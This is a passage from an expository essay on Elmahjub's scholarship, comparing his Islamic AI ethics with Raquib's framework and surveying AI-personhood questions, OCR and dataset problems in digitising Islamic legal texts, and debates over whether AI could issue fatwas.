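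Raquib's framework treats AI as a force that changes what people want and how they live. Under it, the question of why a society wants a machine comes before the question of how to use it. The framework also covers the energy used to train models, the low pay of the workers who label data, and the moral growth that people may miss when machines take over caring for others. Elmahjub starts from particular ethical uncertainties, such as privacy or an imminent car crash. The crash paper takes the self-driving car for granted, whereas someone following Raquib's approach would first ask whether a city needs it. That question is little help to a programmer, but a transport ministry could use it when deciding what to license.

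Raquib and her co-authors describe Islam as offering agreed sources and a strong consensus about the good life. Elmahjub sees Islam as a tradition of argument, and sees no good reason to treat its ethics as an absolute system. The evidence favors his view, at least on the crash case, where al-Ghazali and al-Shatibi plainly disagree. His own selection is narrow, though. He acknowledges in the end-of-life article that he covered leading figures of the Sunni schools and left out Shia jurisprudence.

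Raquib's framework uses Islamic jurisprudence to assess particular uses of AI. It sorts benefits into essentials, needs and enhancements, and classes faster diagnosis by AI as an enhancement. Under the framework, a hospital should therefore avoid an AI system that puts lives at greater risk than a human doctor would. The framework also rules out software that informs prison sentences by predicting who will reoffend, based on a classical principle called blocking the means, which forbids steps likely to lead to harm.

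Elmahjub is wary of ready-made verdicts. He criticises jurists who apply the old rule that medical treatment is optional to dying patients without asking how it fits with the duty to preserve life. Some caution is wise. Raquib's verdict on diagnosis, for example, depends on whether the machine makes dangerous mistakes more often than the doctor. If it makes them less often, the same ranking of life above efficiency becomes an argument for using it.

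Still, Raquib's approach can settle some cases that Elmahjub leaves open, because it always puts the good of the community above the good of the individual. Applied literally to the crash, this principle seems to require the car to swerve, which is al-Shatibi's answer. That would be odd for a framework so critical of utilitarian calculation, and Raquib might well object that five pedestrians don't count as a community.

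### Islamic AI ethics in 2025 and 2026

Later writers have also looked to the maqasid and fiqh for guidance on AI. Kannike and Fahm's *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective* (2025) examines how basic Islamic principles could guide AI governance, including the use of machine learning for interpretation. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, develops a framework from fiqh for building and using AI responsibly.

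Other researchers have turned Islamic values into scored tests. IslamTrust, which Lahmar and colleagues released in 2025, compares the values expressed in models' answers with principles that Sunni Muslims agree on. According to *JaleesBench*, the best model matched them only 66.5 per cent of the time. Relying on consensus gives the testers an answer key, but it leaves out questions that jurists disagree on, such as whether the car should swerve. To test a model in the spirit of Elmahjub's paper, researchers would have to check whether it can explain both al-Ghazali's answer and al-Shatibi's, and find a way to score it if it then chooses one.

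## Teaching, research and AI for Islamic legal texts since 2024

A model can explain al-Ghazali's view of the crash only if it has access to his books or accurate accounts of them. Much of the Islamic legal tradition exists only on paper or as images of pages that software must convert into text. Elmahjub took up this problem in 2025. By then he was teaching law and computer science students together at Qatar University, where he had also led projects on virtual worlds and on courts.

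### At Qatar University

Elmahjub's field in the College of Law is private law, and he was an associate professor by 2023. Neither of his recent biographies gives the year he arrived, and they differ on his role at the university's Centre for Law and Development. Harvard Law School called him the centre's chair in April 2025, while the Islamic Law Blog calls him interim director in an undated text that is otherwise almost identical. He may have moved from one post to the other, or both titles may describe the same job.

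In spring 2024 Qatar University introduced an elective, "Information Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law", for law and computing students. Elmahjub teaches it with Khaled Shaban, a computer scientist. Judging by the crash paper, the two groups might need each other. A lawyer drafting a rule for self-driving cars has to know what a programmer can specify, and the programmer may not realise that writing the specification means taking a side in an old moral dispute.

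Elmahjub also supervised a master's thesis on who should pay when an AI system causes harm. Qatari law has no specific rules for AI and classes it as property. In *The Prospects of Granting a Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligence*, Watan Khah asked whether the law should treat an AI system as a legal person, as it treats a company. The system could then owe compensation and hold rights in what it produces. The thesis compares the "human agent" theory, under which an owner, user, operator or manufacturer is liable for avoidable harm, with the "electronic personality" theory, under which a highly autonomous machine is itself liable.

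Watan Khah recommended that Qatar create a form of legal personality designed for AI. A register like the one for companies would list each system's assets, which could be used to pay its debts, and the people connected to it. Courts could impose measures such as travel bans on those people when enforcing a judgment. However, a system's assets may not cover the damage. Unless someone else had to make up the difference, the victim would be worse off than under a rule that makes the manufacturer pay, and the manufacturer would have a reason to keep the assets small.

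These are the student's conclusions, and Elmahjub may not share them. One is hard to reconcile with his own theory of intellectual property. Watan Khah wanted a test for when a work is entirely the product of AI, so that the law could protect it. Elmahjub's book accepts personal need, reward for labour and efficiency as grounds for an exclusive right. Personal need does not apply to a machine, and it is hard to see what rewarding its labour would mean. Efficiency is a reason to pay the people who build the machine.

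### Virtual worlds and court decisions

Basyoni, Qayyum and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Generative AI-Driven Metaverse*, suggested two other ways to treat such works. The law could assign ownership according to how much a human contributed, or put purely AI-generated works in the public domain by default. Elmahjub is the fourth of the survey's seven authors, who also include Shaban and Qadir, and the only one from the College of Law. The survey was supported by a Qatar University grant and appeared in an IEEE journal in October 2025. It concerns the metaverse, online environments that mix the real and the virtual, and much of it reviews methods for detecting AI-generated text, images and video.

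In virtual spaces owned by multinational companies, people from many countries meet, often under false names. It is unclear whose law applies when one of them wrongs another. In its legal pages, the survey proposes "jurisdiction-by-design", in which the platform applies rules according to where users are or what they have agreed to by contract. European data protection law already follows a person's location in a similar way. But people can disguise their location, and a contract would in practice let the company choose the law. Elmahjub and Suzor had objected to much the same power in copyright contracts.

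The survey also warns that models trained mostly on English may push aside non-Western views, and it calls for tests of fairness and cultural relevance as well as language. Such tests would turn the pluralist benchmarking that Elmahjub proposed in 2023 into benchmarks in the engineering sense.

In April 2025, three months before the journal received this survey, Harvard's biography already mentioned the metaverse work and an IEEE publication, so it may refer to another paper. Both biographies also credit Elmahjub with leading a project on "predictive modeling in judicial systems". Such models generally estimate how a court will decide a case from past decisions. Neither biography identifies the courts, the method or any results. Researchers have tried to predict judgments since at least 1957, when Kort applied quantitative methods to US Supreme Court cases on the right to counsel. A shortage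 of large, well-labelled collections of decisions has long limited the field.

### What AI could do for jurists

Islamic law has a similar shortage. In *From Manuscripts to Digital Corpus*, a March 2025 essay for the Islamic Law Blog, Elmahjub argues that AI could transform the work of jurists if jurists and engineers first put the sources in order. He imagines a jurist in Cairo who uses a chatbot to compare rulings from several madhhabs in minutes. But the chatbot has difficulty with a fourteenth-century manuscript because the script is cursive and the page has decayed.

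Some tools already existed. Fatwa ChatBot used fairly basic techniques to answer common questions, which left experts more time for difficult ones. Mufti.ai searched transcripts of Islamic lectures and used a language model to write answers from the results, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Usul.ai was the most ambitious. Elmahjub describes it in one passage as training models on a library of over 8,000 legal texts, but in another he gives that number as the project's aim.

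Besides faster answers, Elmahjub hopes that a program with enough text could trace how an opinion spread between schools and regions, which no single reader could do across thousands of books. Such a tool would also have made it quicker to collect the Quran commentaries that Cinar found missing from *An Islamic Vision of Intellectual Property*, though Elmahjub would still have had to decide which of them supported his argument.

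Four obstacles stand in the way: the scarcity of Arabic data, incomplete collections, unstructured sources and the demands of issuing fatwas.

Elmahjub compares the digital resources for Islamic law with those for Anglo-American law. Westlaw and LexisNexis spent decades building orderly databases of English-language law, so their owners could add AI assistants fairly easily. Arabic libraries such as al-Maktaba al-Shamela give access to the texts but often lack advanced search and the software connections that an AI tool needs. Most of the large public datasets for language models are also in English.

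The effect appears even in answers to simple questions. In *The Book and AI*, the introduction to the same roundtable, Rabb and Syed report that when they asked the main chatbots about comparative law, some answers covered American, British, European, Chinese and Latin American law but left out Islamic law. When they asked about Islamic law directly, the chatbots often gave generalities and invented information.

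Recorded lectures and spoken fatwas pose a further difficulty because scholars often speak in a regional dialect, while much speech-recognition software was trained on news broadcasts in Modern Standard Arabic. Elmahjub is encouraged by AlcLaM, a model which was trained on 3.4 million sentences from Arabic social media and outperformed some larger models. Social media posts are good training data for dialect, but probably not for the vocabulary of inheritance or contract.

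### From a scanned page to a wrong ruling

Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. Arabic is hard for OCR because the letters join and small marks above and below them can change a word. Elmahjub gives the example of *kitāb*, which usually means "book". Arabic writers often leave out short vowels, and the same four letters can also spell *kuttāb*, "scribes".

Elmahjub describes the consequences in general terms: the software misreads the word, the AI tool misidentifies the passage and puts it in the wrong category, and a later search finds the wrong rulings. In a manual of fiqh, *kitāb* often introduces a main division, such as the book of sales or the book of marriage. If, for example, the scanner garbled the heading for marriage, the program that catalogues the manual could miss the start of the new division and file its rules under sales. When someone later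 asked whether a buyer may withdraw from a sale, the search could return a rule about withdrawing from a marriage, and the language model could turn it into a fluent answer.

This kind of mistake is hard to catch because the source is real. A jurist who opened the manual would see the problem at once, but someone who only wanted an answer probably wouldn't open it.

Context will often prevent such errors, as it does for human readers, who routinely supply missing vowels. Losing the short word *lā* ("not") would be more dangerous, because "it is not permitted" would become "it is permitted", and readers could not detect the error from the grammar.

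The accuracy of Arabic OCR depends heavily on the material. One project Elmahjub cites had reached at least 97 per cent accuracy per character on common Arabic and Persian typefaces. At 97 per cent, if the errors fell at random, about one five-letter word in seven would contain a mistake. A newer model, Qalam, got 0.80 per cent of words wrong in tests on handwriting and 1.18 per cent in ordinary OCR, or roughly one word in 125 and one in 85. Elmahjub calls this impressive but adds that Qalam needs further testing. He also quotes Alghyaline, who in a 2023 review called Arabic OCR "still an unsolved problem". These figures were current in early 2025, and good test results did not guarantee similar accuracy on a faded manuscript.

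### How a collection can hide a school

Even a perfectly scanned library can mislead if it contains too little from some schools of law. Elmahjub warns that unbalanced data strengthens the large madhhabs, such as the Hanafi and Shafi'i, at the expense of minority views. Suppose one relevant passage in a hundred comes from a small school such as the Ibadi, which is strongest in Oman, and a chatbot picks ten relevant passages at random to write each answer. About nine answers in ten would use nothing from that school. The chatbot might then report that jurists agree because the passages it retrieved left out those who disagree.

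Elmahjub asks for a "diverse, representative dataset", but it is unclear what the dataset should represent. It could reflect how many people follow each school, how many books each school produced, or how many of those books survive, and these can differ widely. According to Rabb and Syed's summary, Sohaib Baig's contribution to the roundtable examined catalogue data for more than two million Islamic manuscripts from 3,000 libraries and found that the places the legal manuscripts came from did not match where one would expect Hanafi practice. Rabb and Syed mention the destruction of books in Central Asia, South Asia, Iraq and Palestine as one possible reason for such gaps. A dataset made by digitising everything that survives would therefore reproduce the losses.

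Labelling texts may help more than adjusting their proportions. Elmahjub praises fatwa databases that sort their contents by madhhab, or school of law, and SHARIAsource, a Harvard collection that records the topic, date, author and legal classification of its texts. With such labels, a program could search for an answer in every school before writing a summary, even if a school has few books. It could also report when it found none. Labels would not recover lost books, and someone would still have to decide which schools to include.

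OpenITI, a project to make premodern Islamic texts readable by computers, held over 7,000 texts in early 2025. Much clearly remained to be done, although comparing that number with Baig's figure of two million manuscripts exaggerates the gap, because libraries often hold many copies of the same work.

### Should a machine issue fatwas?

The fourth obstacle would remain even with better scans and fuller libraries. Elmahjub holds that a system that helps issue fatwas must follow usul al-fiqh by verifying its sources, interpreting them by accepted methods and keeping the maqasid in view. Language models sometimes "hallucinate", inventing a tradition of the Prophet or crediting a real scholar with a book that does not exist. Software can check a quotation against a library, but it is harder to check whether an argument follows the right method, because al-Ghazali and al-Shatibi both worked within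 usul al-fiqh and still reached opposite conclusions.

The Islamic Law Blog published seven essays in the roundtable, and the contributors disagreed about the main problem. Intisar Rabb, a professor of law and history at Harvard, tested seven AI platforms and attributed their poor research mainly to a lack of Islamic sources in their training data. M. Zubair Abbasi, a scholar of Islamic law, set models increasingly difficult questions on Sunni inheritance law. The models organised their answers well but often drew on the wrong sources, weighed them badly or departed from accepted methods of interpretation. Inheritance law should be relatively easy for a machine because the Quran fixes many of the shares as fractions. Abbasi's results suggest that adding Islamic sources to the training data may not be enough, although a model trained on few good examples will also be worse at weighing sources.

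Abbasi wanted Islamic legal scholars to write the tests for these models, as Elmahjub later did with IslamicLegalBench.

He thinks AI should add to traditional scholarship, not replace it. Programs would find and compare texts, leaving jurists more time for interpretation and ethical judgement. Mairaj Syed, a professor of religious studies at the University of California, Davis, likewise expected models to take over routine research. Rabb and Syed tried this on a small scale by asking Google's NotebookLM to summarise the roundtable. It identified the main themes fairly well but got some details wrong, and they substantially revised its summaries.

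But much of Elmahjub's case for keeping jurists in charge relies on faults in AI models that engineers may correct. If a model stopped inventing sources and had been trained on the texts of every school of Islamic law, he would need another reason to leave the final decision to jurists. He calls interpretive and ethical deliberation "uniquely human capabilities" without arguing for it. Zahra Takhshid, a law professor at the University of Denver, came closer to the underlying question in her essay on Shia law. She compared AI with the mujtahid, a scholar qualified to interpret the law, and asked whether an AI-generated fatwa could be legitimate at all. Her question would apply even to an accurate model, whose answers might still lack authority.

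Scholars in Doha have offered a reason of this kind. The Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) belongs to Hamad Bin Khalifa University (HBKU), a different institution from Elmahjub's. He has no documented work with the centre. His biographies do not mention it, and he does not appear in accounts of its 2024 winter school on AI or in HBKU's report of a seminar on AI ethics books.

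At the winter school, which CILE (2024) held online with a Cambridge research centre, Mutaz Alkhatib argued that AI can help spread religious rulings but should not replace the judgement of a mufti, the jurist who gives a fatwa. Like Elmahjub, he worried about biased data. He also pointed to the personal connection between a mufti and the person asking, and to the mufti's moral responsibility for the answer. These last two objections would apply even to a model that made no mistakes, because it would still lack that connection and could not bear that responsibility.

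Samer Rashwani, who also spoke there, wanted to restrict AI to collecting data and checking facts. Elmahjub would also allow it to compare doctrines across the madhhabs. This requires determining which opinions are alike and which differences matter, so a jurist who accepts the comparison relies on AI for some of the interpretation.
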